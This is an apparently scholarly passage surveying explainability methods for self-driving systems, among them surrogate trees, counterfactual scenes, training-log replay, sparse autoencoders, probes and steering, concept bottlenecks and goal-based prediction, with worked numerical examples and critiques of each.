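Suppose a policy brakes in 50 of 1,000 test states. A surrogate tree that never brakes agrees with the policy in the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it misses every braking. Another tree brakes in 45 of those 50 states but also in 60 where the policy drives on, so its fidelity is lower, at 93.5%.

| | Tree that never brakes | Tree that brakes too often |
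| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakings reproduced | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Other decisions reproduced | 950 of 950 | 890 of 950 |
| Overall agreement | 95% | 93.5% |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 91.8% |

Anyone choosing by overall agreement would pick the useless tree. Measuring agreement separately for each action avoids this, but it can still hide an error in a single decision that matters more than the rest. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one imitator agrees with the original policy in every state along its route except the one where it should turn off towards the goal, so it earns nothing. Another disagrees in every state but one, yet earns almost as much as the original because it reaches a different goal worth nearly as much. The imitator that earns nothing still scores far higher on overall agreement.

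### Surrogates for detectors, lane changes and routes

In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (2020), Ponn and colleagues use random forests that work from facts about the scene instead of pixels. They ran three detectors on 36,000 camera images from nuScenes and recorded which of about 126,000 labelled objects each detector found and classified correctly. They then described every object by 22 facts, such as its distance, its orientation and the time of day, and trained one forest per detector to predict whether it would succeed. Shapley values can't cleanly divide credit between facts that duplicate each other, so they dropped most of the duplicates and kept 15 facts.

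They also tried a single decision tree, which would have been easier to read, but it predicted RetinaNet's successes much less accurately than the forest, so they used the forest and explained it with Shapley values. This makes the explanation of the detector more indirect, because the Shapley values describe the forest, which only imitates the detector.

Some of the most useful results did not need a surrogate. Ponn and colleagues grouped the objects by each recorded fact and compared detection rates. The size of the object in the image mattered most, with rates from 0% for the smallest objects to almost 90% for larger ones. Rates differed by about 20 percentage points depending on which way the object faced, and were about 10 points higher for adults than for children. Children also take up less of the image, so these rates alone don't show whether they are harder to detect for any other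 reason. A forest surrogate that receives both size and category can help separate their effects. But it doesn't receive the image, so it can predict when a detector will miss a child but can't show which pixels the detector relied on. It also leaves out false alarms, because a detection that matches no real object has no recorded facts.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) credits Ponn's team with the first analysis of this kind for learned detectors. The 2026 classifier by Cao and colleagues is a surrogate of the same type. It performs poorly on objects that only the camera detector found, which shows that a surrogate can be least accurate for the cases an engineer most wants to understand.

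For planning, Schmidt and colleagues trained a neural policy to earn rewards under a constraint on unsafe behaviour, then built a decision tree that imitates it. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe the tree as verifiable and easy to interpret, but note that Schmidt's team proposed it for motion planning in general and tested it only on lane changes.

Mishra and colleagues fitted a decision tree to a route-planning agent, using states and the actions the agent's policy chose in them. They displayed the tree in a visual interface and tested it with students and experts. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, the visual explanations worked better than text, and experts could use them too. Such a study can show that people understand the tree, but if the tree misrepresents the agent, understanding it will give them false confidence about how the agent behaves. The tree's fidelity to the agent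 therefore has to be measured separately.

### Does a surrogate explain the driving model?

The main objection to surrogates is that their explanations describe the surrogate, which may behave differently from the original model. Bastani and colleagues built a surrogate tree of 31 nodes that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in ordinary tests. They then used a solver, a program that searches for any case violating a condition, to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. They repaired the tree by adding a node and then proved that it never loses.

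Both the flaw and the proof concerned only the tree. They matter if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani's team intended. If the network keeps driving, it would be wrong to attribute the flaw to it or to rely on the proof for its safety. Likewise, a proof about Schmidt's tree is valuable if the tree drives or can veto the network's actions, but not if it only illustrates what the network does.

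Defenders of surrogates can reply that the error is measurable. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating a surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled inputs and showing the estimate to the user. This estimate also limits how often a single rule can be wrong. Suppose a tree disagrees with the driving model in a share ε of states, and a rule in the tree applies to a share p of them. Even if every disagreement falls under that rule, the rule misstates the model's action in at most ε/p of the states it covers. With 5% disagreement overall, a rule that covers half of all driving is wrong at most 10% of the time, but a rule that covers only 5% could be wrong every time. The tree that never brakes can therefore have a low overall error, because the states it gets wrong are rare. The engineer can get a useful estimate for these states by collecting many more of them and measuring agreement on those.

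The bound applies only to states like the tested ones. It also concerns what the model does and not why. Suppose that in all the test recordings the light is red whenever the van is slowing. A tree that asks only about the light will then agree perfectly with a network that responds only to the van. Its fidelity is 100% and its account of the network is false. (Bastani's team do prove a bound on how much reward an imitator loses, but it covers imitators with better-behaved training objectives than decision trees have, and it too says nothing about reasons.)

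The reply therefore works for someone who wants to predict the driving model's actions in familiar conditions. If they also want to know why the model takes those actions, the reply works only if the test includes scenes that separate the possible causes, such as a van slowing at a green light. Recordings may contain few such scenes, so an engineer has to create them.

### Changing the scene until the decision changes

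Zablocki and colleagues cite a proposal that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed it, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. Importance scores address the main factors. A counterfactual explanation addresses the effect of a change by presenting a scene x′ that is as close as possible to the original x but leads to a different decision:

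minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures how much the scene has changed.

A counterfactual explanation can distinguish networks with identical importance scores. In the original scene, the light and the van each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in the network that brakes for either one, and also in a network that brakes only when both are present. But the first network drives on only if the light is green and the van is gone, whereas either change alone is enough for the second. There may also be more than one closest scene in which a network drives on, as with the second network, so a program that presents only "the light turned green" leaves out half of the answer.

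In camera images, the closest x′ is often useless because tiny changes to many pixels, invisible to a person, can alter a network's output without teaching anyone about driving. OCTET, a method by Zemni and colleagues, avoids this by editing whole objects with their scene generator to find edits that change the end-to-end model's decision. They used two sets of real driving images and ran a user study.

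The generator limits what OCTET can find. If it can edit cars but not the position of the sun, no counterfactual will show that glare caused the braking. Its edits may also have side effects, such as changing the shadows on the road when it moves a car. An engineer would have to rule these out before attributing the decision to the car.

Kuznietsov and colleagues classify OCTET's use as surrogate, its scope as local and its mode as importance. The scope is right, but "importance" loses the difference between "either" and "both". The surrogate label is harder to defend. OCTET's generator makes test images, and the driving model itself decides what to do in each. The generator is not interpretable and does not imitate the driving model's decisions.

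### Ranking causes in simulated traffic

CEMA, by Gyevnar and colleagues, looks for counterfactuals in a simulator instead of an image. It uses a probabilistic planner to simulate alternative versions of the scene and analyses which causes affected the car's motion in them. It then selects causes using a model of how people choose them when explaining something, and states them in a sentence.

Simulation can rank causes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a program simulates the junction 100 times with varied lights and traffic. The car brakes in 57 of the 60 runs with a red light (95%) and 10 of the 40 with a green light (25%), a difference of 70 percentage points. It brakes in 40 of the 50 runs where the van slows (80%) and 27 of the other 50 (54%), a difference of 26 points. The light therefore ranks first, and the explanation might read "The car stopped because the light was red."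 The program has to vary the light and the van independently. If they changed together, as they do in real traffic, the calculation would attribute part of the light's effect to the van.

CEMA's ranking is faithful to the extent that the simulated planner behaves like the one in the car. If the simulation runs the car's own planner, each simulated stop is that planner's decision, and the remaining doubt is whether the simulated traffic is realistic. If it runs a different planner, CEMA has the same fidelity problem as a surrogate decision tree.

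Gyevnar's team evaluated CEMA with more than 200 online participants, using explanations written by people as the baseline. This is a demanding test of whether CEMA's explanations sound right to people, but it can't establish whether they are faithful to the planner's workings, because the people who wrote the baseline had no access to those workings either.

Kuznietsov and colleagues, whose review Gyevnar co-wrote, assign CEMA the mode "surrogate" and a global scope, and name the "cognitive model" as the surrogate. But this model describes how people select causes and does not approximate the planner. An explanation of why the car stopped at one junction is also local, not global. "Example" would arguably be a better mode because the simulated scenes are counterfactual examples, although the passenger receives only a sentence and not the scenes themselves.

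### Tracing a decision to past mistakes

Examples can also come from a model's training. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) explains a driving agent's decisions by its logged bad experiences, which are training steps where something went wrong, such as leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. It changes the training log instead of the scene, to examine whether the agent would still make the same decision if a certain mistake had never happened.

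The agent drives in the simulator CARLA and chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. It stores a Q-value for each action in a table rather than using a neural network, and describes states by seven coarse features such as speed and the gap to the nearest object. After each training step, it moves the value of the action taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they could replay the training exactly except for the bad experiences, which they either skipped or kept without their penalties. They trained the agent in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's Q-table, and tested the replayed agents from 40 starting positions. The results table shows how many starts led to the goal in four of the stages.

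| Stage | All experiences | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Loop with four turns | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the penalties often did more harm than skipping the experiences. An agent that keeps an experience without its penalty still learns from the rest of the reward, so it may come to prefer the dangerous action. The size of the effect on the full task is less certain, because bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage and Irfan's team did not test removing equally many ordinary ones.

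To explain single decisions, they looked at moments shortly before one of the altered agents failed, where the fully trained agent would have acted differently. For each of 47 such decisions, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that changed the trained agent's choice when they deleted the experiences or removed their penalties. In 46 cases, the agent then chose the same action as the failing agent, and the median group contained a single experience. In one case, the agent braked and steered left rather than accelerating straight ahead because, in training episode 435, going straight from that state had taken it off the road. With that experience deleted, it chose to go straight.

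Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision. However, in 26 cases there were also ordinary experiences of the failing agent's action in the same state, and removing those changed the decision in 6, so the bad experiences are not always the whole explanation. Many of the agent's choices were also close to ties, which makes them easy to reverse. The trained agent rarely reached the states in question. When the researchers put it in control at such a state in nine failing runs, it reached the goal in three, but without the experiences used as the explanation it failed in all nine.

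D'BEAST comes closest to the mode "example" as Kuznietsov and colleagues define it, and their tables have no entries for that mode. It avoids the fidelity problem of surrogates because the replay uses the agent's own learning rule and reproduces its table exactly. This exactness depends on the agent using a table. In a neural network, each update changes parameters that affect many states at once, so Irfan's team expect that extending the method to networks would require estimating each experience's influence and testing how faithful those estimates are. Even with a table, replaying an edited log doesn't show what the agent would have learned if it were retrained from the start, because without its early mistakes it would have explored different roads.

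## Concepts extracted from trained driving networks

Each value in the lookup table of Irfan's driving agent belongs to one action in one state, but the numbers inside a neural network are not labelled this way. For any scene, each layer computes one number per unit, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if several unrelated things, such as red lights and shop signs, give it a high value.

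The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more things than it has units. Each thing gets a direction, a particular combination of values across the units. Suppose a layer with two units represents a red light as (1, 0), a car ahead as (−0.5, 0.87) and a kerb as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the same value for the car and the kerb, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. The two values together identify any of the three, as long as only one is present.

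### Rewriting an activation from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. An engineer trains it on activations recorded from the driving network, whose own parameters stay fixed. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, give the reconstruction loss as

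‖x − D E(x)‖²

where x is the activation, the encoder E turns x into a list z with one strength per dictionary entry, and the columns of D are the directions. To keep the list short, the encoder retains only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, write this rule as

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx, k))

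where W holds the encoder's weights and ReLU also removes any negative values.

An encoder can miss a concept in a particular scene even when the dictionary contains it. In the two-unit layer, suppose W contains the same three directions as D and k is 1. A red light of strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). Multiplying x by the three directions gives 2 for the light, −1 for the car and −1 for the kerb. The encoder keeps the 2, and the reconstruction is exact. If a car of strength 1 also appears, x becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder keeps 1.5 for the light and assigns zero to the car, and the loss is about 0.75. Raising k to 2 would not help, because the car's product is zero.

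The loss has no terms for cars or lights, so after training the dictionary entries, also called units, have only numbers, and a person has to find names for them.

### Probes and steering

A linear probe tests for a concept chosen in advance. To look for "car ahead", an engineer collects activation vectors x from scenes with and without a car ahead, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive only when there is one. If the probe works on new scenes, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, though later layers may not use it.

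Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained probes on five vision-language models small enough to run on a vehicle's computer. They rendered sets of images in CARLA that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was ahead. The probes detected the presence of a pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 metres and less well beyond that, but mostly could not detect which way the pedestrian was facing. In some cases the probe succeeded but the model still answered the question wrongly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, which better image features would not fix. In a perceptual failure, the probe cannot detect the concept.

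Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. The engineer adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation,

x′ = x + τv

and lets the remaining layers run. When Theodoridis and colleagues steered one model towards "no person", the pedestrian disappeared from its description of a road. They write that the rest of each description stays accurate. In that example, however, a stop sign also turned into a yield sign, and in another, steering from one traffic barrel to two produced a pair of traffic cones. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) steers robots in a similar way, along directions for speed and direction of movement.)

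In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied both techniques to driving policies trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and to SMART, a network that predicts traffic. Their probes predicted which of 64 grid cells another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They trained the same probes on the raw input for comparison, because a probe could succeed using the vehicle's current position and speed alone.

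In simulated runs that ended in a collision, the signal for nearby vehicles became strong only in the last second. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies detect the critical vehicle too late. But the sample excludes runs in which the signal rose earlier and the car avoided the crash. Comparing the collisions with near misses would show whether the late signal contributed to the collisions.

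They then added the probe's direction for a different future position to another vehicle's activation and used a second probe to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is evidence that the representation of the other vehicle influences the representation of the plan, but it doesn't show that the car would have driven differently. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how often the plan changes under any disturbance of that size.

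### Speed as a direction

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) had earlier used probes and steering on networks that forecast the movements of road users. Taş and Wagner sorted recorded movements into classes with simple thresholds, such as "low speed" for under 25 km/h and "high speed" for over 50 km/h. A probe on RedMotion, one of the three networks they studied, identified the speed class correctly in 94.5% of cases on the Waymo dataset and 75.3% on the Argoverse 2 dataset.

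The steering direction for speed is the main direction of the differences found by subtracting the activations of slow road users from those of fast ones, refined with a sparse autoencoder of 128 entries. On Waymo's data, the forecast speed changed almost linearly with the strength at which this direction was added, with a correlation of 0.993 and an R² of 0.984. A strength of −50 lowered the speed by roughly 50%. The autoencoder added little, since the unrefined direction had already reached a correlation of 0.988 and an R² of 0.969. On Argoverse 2, where the probe was less accurate, the unrefined direction reached a correlation of only 0.877 and an R² of 0.275.

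Taş and Wagner also altered Waymo's recordings so that everyone's future speed was about half the real one. RedMotion's closest forecast was off by 3.27 metres on average. Steering with a strength of −50 cut this error to 1.17 metres, and strengths of −30 and −70 cut it to 1.69 and 1.81 metres. The control is impressive, but Taş and Wagner knew the size of the slowdown because they had created it, whereas a car in a city with slower traffic would have to estimate it.

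The names of the directions are less reliable, because "speed", "acceleration" and "agent type" (from pedestrian to vehicle) lie only 7 to 10 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected this, as vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it means that making a pedestrian "faster" also makes the pedestrian's activation more like a vehicle's. When they added a strong "right" direction to the activation of a car turning left, the model forecast that the car would stand still. They suggest that the addition cancelled out the left turn in the car's past movement.

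### An autoencoder in front of the scorer

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS and iPad, two end-to-end models that score many candidate trajectories and choose the highest-scoring one. They placed the autoencoder directly before the scorer, where each candidate has one vector that combines the scene with the car's own state. An autoencoder unit can therefore be active for one candidate and inactive for another in the same scene.

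For GTRS they chose a dictionary of 256 entries with 64 active at a time, which is a lot of concepts for anyone to read for each candidate. They recommend a layer of about 256 numbers, so the dictionary need not be larger than the layer, although superposition is the reason for wanting a larger one. The autoencoders of Gagvani and colleagues also have as many entries as the layer has numbers, 384, but only 24 are active at a time. Motzkus and Bernhard found that larger dictionaries spread the car's speed and acceleration over several units, and worried that these dictionaries might memorize individual recordings.

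They name the units by inspecting the scenes in which each is most active, and they group units that tend to be active together. They also trace a candidate's score back through a single unit to the camera image, which gives a heat map for that unit. In one scene, unit 162, which they associate with yellow road markings at left turns, was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. The unit's activity showed that a left turn was available, and its negative contribution showed that the turn had scored lower than another candidate.

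They warn that the heat maps can be misleading. A unit may respond to lighting or to the layout of the whole scene, neither of which has a specific location to highlight, and heat maps from the convolutional layers of GTRS tend to be brightest in the middle of the image. One of their most useful findings did not depend on naming what the units represent. When they removed iPad's rear camera image, no unit changed, which suggests that the camera has no influence on which trajectory the model chooses.

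### From units to scoring heads

GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the driving score, such as progress, collisions and traffic-light compliance. Circuit analysis looks for the units that influence each head. Motzkus and Bernhard first estimate the influence of every unit i on a head f:

αᵢ = (∂f/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where z̄ᵢ is the unit's average value. If raising a unit by 1 raises the head's output by 0.02, and the unit is at 5 when its average is 2, the estimate is 0.06. Gradients are only reliable for small changes, so for the strongest candidates they set the unit to its average, rerun the scorer and record how much the output really changes. Finally, for each head, they keep the units whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect on that head.

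They applied this to a group of units active when a car was ahead, using the ten scenes that activated each unit most. The units influenced every head. They influenced the collision heads much more strongly for candidates that would hit the car in front, as they should. But unit 58, one of the "car ahead" units, also influenced the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often appears at a junction with a light. If so, GTRS has a form of the causal confusion illustrated by the van and the red light.

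The last step of the analysis exaggerates how widely the group matters. It sets the threshold relative to the largest effect on each head, so in a circuit restricted to one group of units, every head keeps at least one unit, however small that unit's effect.

### Switching units off

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three units of GTRS permanently to zero and scored the chosen trajectories on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its overall score, EPDMS, combines progress with penalties for collisions and broken rules. Inserting an autoencoder changes EPDMS even before any unit is zeroed, because GTRS's trajectory scorer receives a reconstruction instead of the original activation.

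| Version of GTRS | EPDMS |
| --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.524 |
| Autoencoder with 128 entries, 32 active | 0.418 |
| Autoencoder with 256 entries, 64 active (the chosen one) | 0.496 |
| Autoencoder with 1,024 entries, 128 active | 0.552 |
| The chosen autoencoder with units 177, 59 and 71 off | 0.593 |

The chosen autoencoder reproduces 99.5% of the variance in the activations, but inserting it lowered the score by 0.028 points. Switching off the three units raised the score by 0.096 compared with the model containing the autoencoder, but by only 0.069 compared with the unmodified model, which is the fairer comparison if the goal is better driving. Inserting the largest autoencoder in the table raised the score by 0.028 with every unit left on. Approximating the activation can therefore improve the score by itself, although by less than switching off the three units did.

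The detailed scores suggest that the altered model drives more cautiously. Its score for staying within the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Motzkus and Bernhard chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and units 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. They report no comparison with switching off three other units, so many such disturbances might have the same effect.

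The experiment also does not test the finding about the traffic-light head. Unit 58 stayed on, and traffic-light compliance rose only from 0.9987 to 0.9989. There were so few violations to begin with that this benchmark could hardly have shown an improvement.

### A place in the taxonomy

These methods are post-hoc, and the networks they explain are sub-symbolic. Kuznietsov and colleagues have in mind post-hoc methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs, but probes and autoencoders also need its activations.

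Mode is harder to assign. The contribution of unit 162 to one trajectory's score is an importance score for a concept instead of a pixel, and Speith's way of classifying TCAV would cover it. But the dictionary as a whole lists what a layer can represent and doesn't give importance scores. An autoencoder isn't a surrogate in the usual sense either, since it imitates one layer and leaves the decision to the opaque layers after it. It does share the main weakness of surrogates, because the circuits describe GTRS with the autoencoder inserted, and the scores in the table show that this model behaves differently from the original.

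Scope varies with use. A unit's contribution to one trajectory is local, the analysis of collisions by Jeon and colleagues covers a cohort, and the dictionary is global. An entry in the taxonomy would need several values for scope and probably two for mode. The layer analysis of Alpamayo 1 by Panda and colleagues would be even harder to place, because it measures how far activations move without attaching a concept to any direction.

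### Whether an intervention confirms the name

Motzkus and Bernhard argue that their interventions show that the concepts are functionally relevant and not mere correlations. If switching off a unit changes the score, the unit influences the score, at least in the model with the autoencoder inserted. But the change would be the same whatever the unit was called, so it isn't evidence that the name is correct.

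For unit 58 the name decides what the finding means. Suppose that the scenes that activated it most all showed cars queuing at junctions, and that the unit responds to the junction as much as to the car. Its influence on the traffic-light head would then be reasonable, and there would be no causal confusion to report. To find out, an engineer could add a car ahead on an open road, remove the cars from a junction, and see which edit changes the unit. (The problem does not arise in the same form for a network such as Losch's, whose training ties each channel to a named concept.)

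Gagvani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a planner that uses a single front camera. They used an image editor to turn green lights red, add stop signs or add pedestrians, while keeping the car's past motion and route instruction the same. They then directly raised the activation of each unit that responded most to an edit and measured the change in braking. If a unit that responds to red lights also carries their effect on the plan, raising its activation should make the car brake.

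The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so a unit's response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues call the effects positively aligned but moderate, though the correlation is weak. Flawed edits may have weakened the result. In one image, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted parked cars.

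In the same paper, groups of units that tended to be active together matched the route instruction (left, right or straight on) in 98.3% of scenes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the planner receives that instruction as an input, in the same vector that the autoencoder later rewrites. The groups may largely recover that input.

Activation steering worked well for some units. Raising the activation of unit 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. An engineer could use the unit to make the planner brake harder, but would still need to find out what in the scene activates it before citing it as a reason for a stop.

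## Inherently interpretable perception and planning

After the autoencoders in the previous section were trained, people named their units by looking at the scenes that activated them. An engineer can also choose the concepts before training and train the network to use them. Koh and colleagues introduced a general design for this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

### Named concepts in the middle of a network

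A concept bottleneck model has two parts, which *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) defines as functions f and g. The training examples contain an input x, the correct output y and labels c for k concepts. The model learns

ĉ = f(x),  ŷ = g(ĉ)

where ĉ holds the k concept estimates. Because g never receives x, everything that affects the output has to pass through those estimates. Koh's team used the design to grade arthritis from images of knees.

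For the car behind the van, suppose f estimates "red light" at 0.9 and "van slowing" at 0.8, g multiplies these by 0.6 and 0.3, and the car brakes when the sum exceeds 0.5. The braking score is 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78, so the car brakes. If an engineer sets "red light" to 0, the score falls to 0.24 and the car does not brake. If the engineer instead sets "van slowing" to 0, the score is 0.54 and the car still brakes. The engineer can therefore tell, without editing an image or retraining the network, that the red light was decisive.

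### Street scenes through 70 concepts

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, put a layer of this kind into PSPNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, building or one of 16 other classes. They chose 70 concepts: 59 parts, such as "car wheel" and "building window", and 11 materials, such as brick and foliage. They left out whole objects because a "car" concept would only move the classification to an earlier layer.

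They first trained linear classifiers to recognize the concepts from the output of one PSPNet layer, using a separate collection of labelled images. They then retrained the later layers to take only the concept scores as input.

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, repeated this with a second network, MS-OCRNet. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels assigned to that class in both the prediction and the correct labels by the number assigned to it in either, then averages these ratios over the classes.

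| Position of the concept layer | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No concept layer | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Early | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Middle | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Late | – | 77.3% |
| After PSPNet's pyramid module | 74.7% | – |

Placing concepts in the middle of PSPNet loses only 0.2 points, but several ordinary neural network layers still follow them. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos and colleagues (2020) object that these later layers are highly non-linear and therefore hard to study. A reader can see that the network found a wheel and a windscreen, but not how it combined them.

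Placing the concept layer later leaves less of the network unexplained, but in the 2019 experiments accuracy fell most when the layer was second to last. That model scored 65.1%, compared with 76.2% for a PSPNet that had the same extra training but no concept layer.

Marcos and colleagues discuss a simpler design in which one linear layer turns concepts into the output. This layer is easy to interpret, but each concept contributes the same amount whatever else is in the scene, so the layer can't represent the rule that a red light matters only if it governs the car's own lane. Their own design forms small groups of concepts and bases the output on the few strongest groups.

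Segmentation quality also depends on the number of concepts. With the layer after the pyramid module, Losch and colleagues got an mIoU of 76.4% from 377 concepts, 72.8% from 70, 65.1% from 36 and 26.0% from 6. The six-concept network still labelled 82.1% of pixels correctly, because road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image. Cyclists take up so few pixels that pixel accuracy is a poor guide to whether a short list of concepts is safe.

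The named layer does help engineers diagnose errors, because they can see whether a wrong label came from missing evidence, such as no wheels found on a car, or from evidence for two classes at once. Losch and colleagues also trained small networks on the concept scores to estimate how far to trust each prediction. With these estimates, they could select a subset containing over 75% of the samples, on which accuracy exceeded 99%. This would be useful for monitoring, though the remaining samples presumably include most of the difficult cases.

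### When a concept carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when later layers use numerical differences in a concept estimate that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the estimate for "red light" is 0.90 when the light is red and the crossing is empty, and 0.95 when the light is red and someone is on the crossing. A person reads both values as "red", but if g is a neural network, it can learn to brake harder at 0.95. The explanation would then attribute the harder braking to the light, and testing how accurately the unit detects red lights would not reveal the problem.

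Losch's team did not set out to measure leakage, but three of their results bear on it.

The 2021 paper tried applying softmax to the concept scores, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. Scores of 8, 2 and −1 become about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001. If the last score were −5 instead, the shares would hardly change, so later layers could make little use of the difference. With softmax, the mIoU fell from 74.7% to 43.0%, which suggests that the later layers rely heavily on variation in the scores that doesn't affect which concept scores highest. Softmax also makes concepts compete and can make a network harder to train, which may explain some of the fall.

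The 2019 paper compared concepts relevant to streets with irrelevant ones. The relevant concepts gave better results in small sets, but the difference was negligible in sets of 86 or more. Losch and colleagues conjecture that these larger sets contain more concepts than the task needs. That would explain why adding relevant concepts stops helping, but not why irrelevant ones do equally well. A likelier explanation is that each concept score is a weighted sum of the layer's original values, and 86 different sums preserve much of the original information regardless of which concepts they are named after.

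They also deleted all positive evidence for one kind of object. With the concept layer after block 4 of PSPNet, deleting the building concepts reduced the score for buildings from 91.4% to 0%, while the score for cars stayed above 93%. With the layer after the pyramid module, buildings still scored 25.5% after the same deletion, and cars scored 25.7% after the car concepts were deleted. The network was getting information about cars from concepts with other names. Some of this information may be legitimate, as metal and glass are evidence of a car, so this is the weakest of the three results as evidence of leakage.

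Allowing fewer values is one way to restrict leakage. A second type of layer in the 2021 paper switches on a single channel at each location in the image. With 20 channels, a location can carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. But this layer learns its channels without concept labels, so a person has to name them afterwards.

### Comparison with stored examples

A prototype network explains its output by resemblance. During training it learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors that stand for typical pieces of an image, such as a head and shoulders. For a new image, it turns each region into a vector z, measures the distance from z to every prototype pⱼ, and adds up the similarities:

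score = Σⱼ wⱼ × sim(z, pⱼ)

where sim is high when the distance is small and wⱼ is the weight of the prototype. If the weights are both 1 and a region has a similarity of 0.9 to "head and shoulders" and 0.2 to "legs", the score for "pedestrian" is 1.1, mostly from the upper body. The network can display the training image closest to each prototype, so that an engineer sees what the region supposedly resembled. Feifel and colleagues applied prototypes to pedestrian detection, where this could show, for instance, that a detector has no prototype for people whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

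The sum faithfully shows how the score arose, but the similarity is harder to interpret. The network measures distance between its internal vectors, and two regions may be close because they share a background or brightness that a person comparing them wouldn't consider. Losch and colleagues similarly object that when a network learns its own concepts or prototypes, there is no guarantee that people can interpret them. They avoided this problem by fixing the concepts in advance, which requires labels for each one.

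### Inferring another driver's goal

A planner usually works from objects and distances, so its designer can give every step a meaning. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, which predicts what other vehicles will do by inferring which goal would make sense of their behaviour so far.

For each nearby vehicle, IGP2 lists possible goals, such as the exits of a junction. It then looks for routes to each goal using a short list of macro actions. "Exit left", for example, means following the lane to the exit point, giving way to traffic with priority and turning left. IGP2 computes two plans per goal. One is the best plan from the place where the vehicle first came into view. The other follows the vehicle's actual path up to now and continues from there as well as possible. Each plan earns a reward based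 on driving time, smoothness, the curvature of the path and the distance to the vehicle in front. If the best plan earns r̂ and the plan that includes the observed path earns r̄, the likelihood of the observed path s given goal G is

L(s | G) = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

with β set to 1. The difference r̂ − r̄ is the extra cost of what the driver has done so far, assuming that G is the goal. Slowing down before a junction costs little for a driver who is about to turn and a lot for one who is going straight on.

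Suppose the van ahead slows down, and the extra cost is 0.2 for turning and 1.6 for going straight on. The likelihoods are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.20. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, IGP2 gives turning a probability of 0.82/(0.82 + 0.20) ≈ 0.80 and going straight on about 0.20.

Only the difference between the extra costs affects this result. Extra costs of 10.2 and 11.6 would give the same probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, although the van's path would then fit neither goal. A driver looking for a parking space might produce such a path, and IGP2 would still predict a turn with 80% confidence. Doubling all the rewards would also change the result, because it would double the difference from 1.4 to 2.8 and raise the probability of turning to 0.94 on the same observations.

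The "likelihood" L can exceed 1 because IGP2 searches for the plan with the shortest driving time but scores it by a reward that includes smoothness. A driver's actual path may therefore receive a higher reward than the supposedly best plan. This doesn't harm the final probabilities, which IGP2 rescales to sum to 1, but L is better understood as a score of how well a path fits a goal.

### Searching over manoeuvres

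Once a second, IGP2 runs 30 simulations to choose its own car's manoeuvre. At the start of each, it samples a goal and a path for every other vehicle from the probabilities it has just computed. It then tries a sequence of up to five macro actions for its own car, scores the outcome, and uses the score to update the estimated value of each action in the sequence. After the last simulation, it carries out whichever first action has the highest estimated value.

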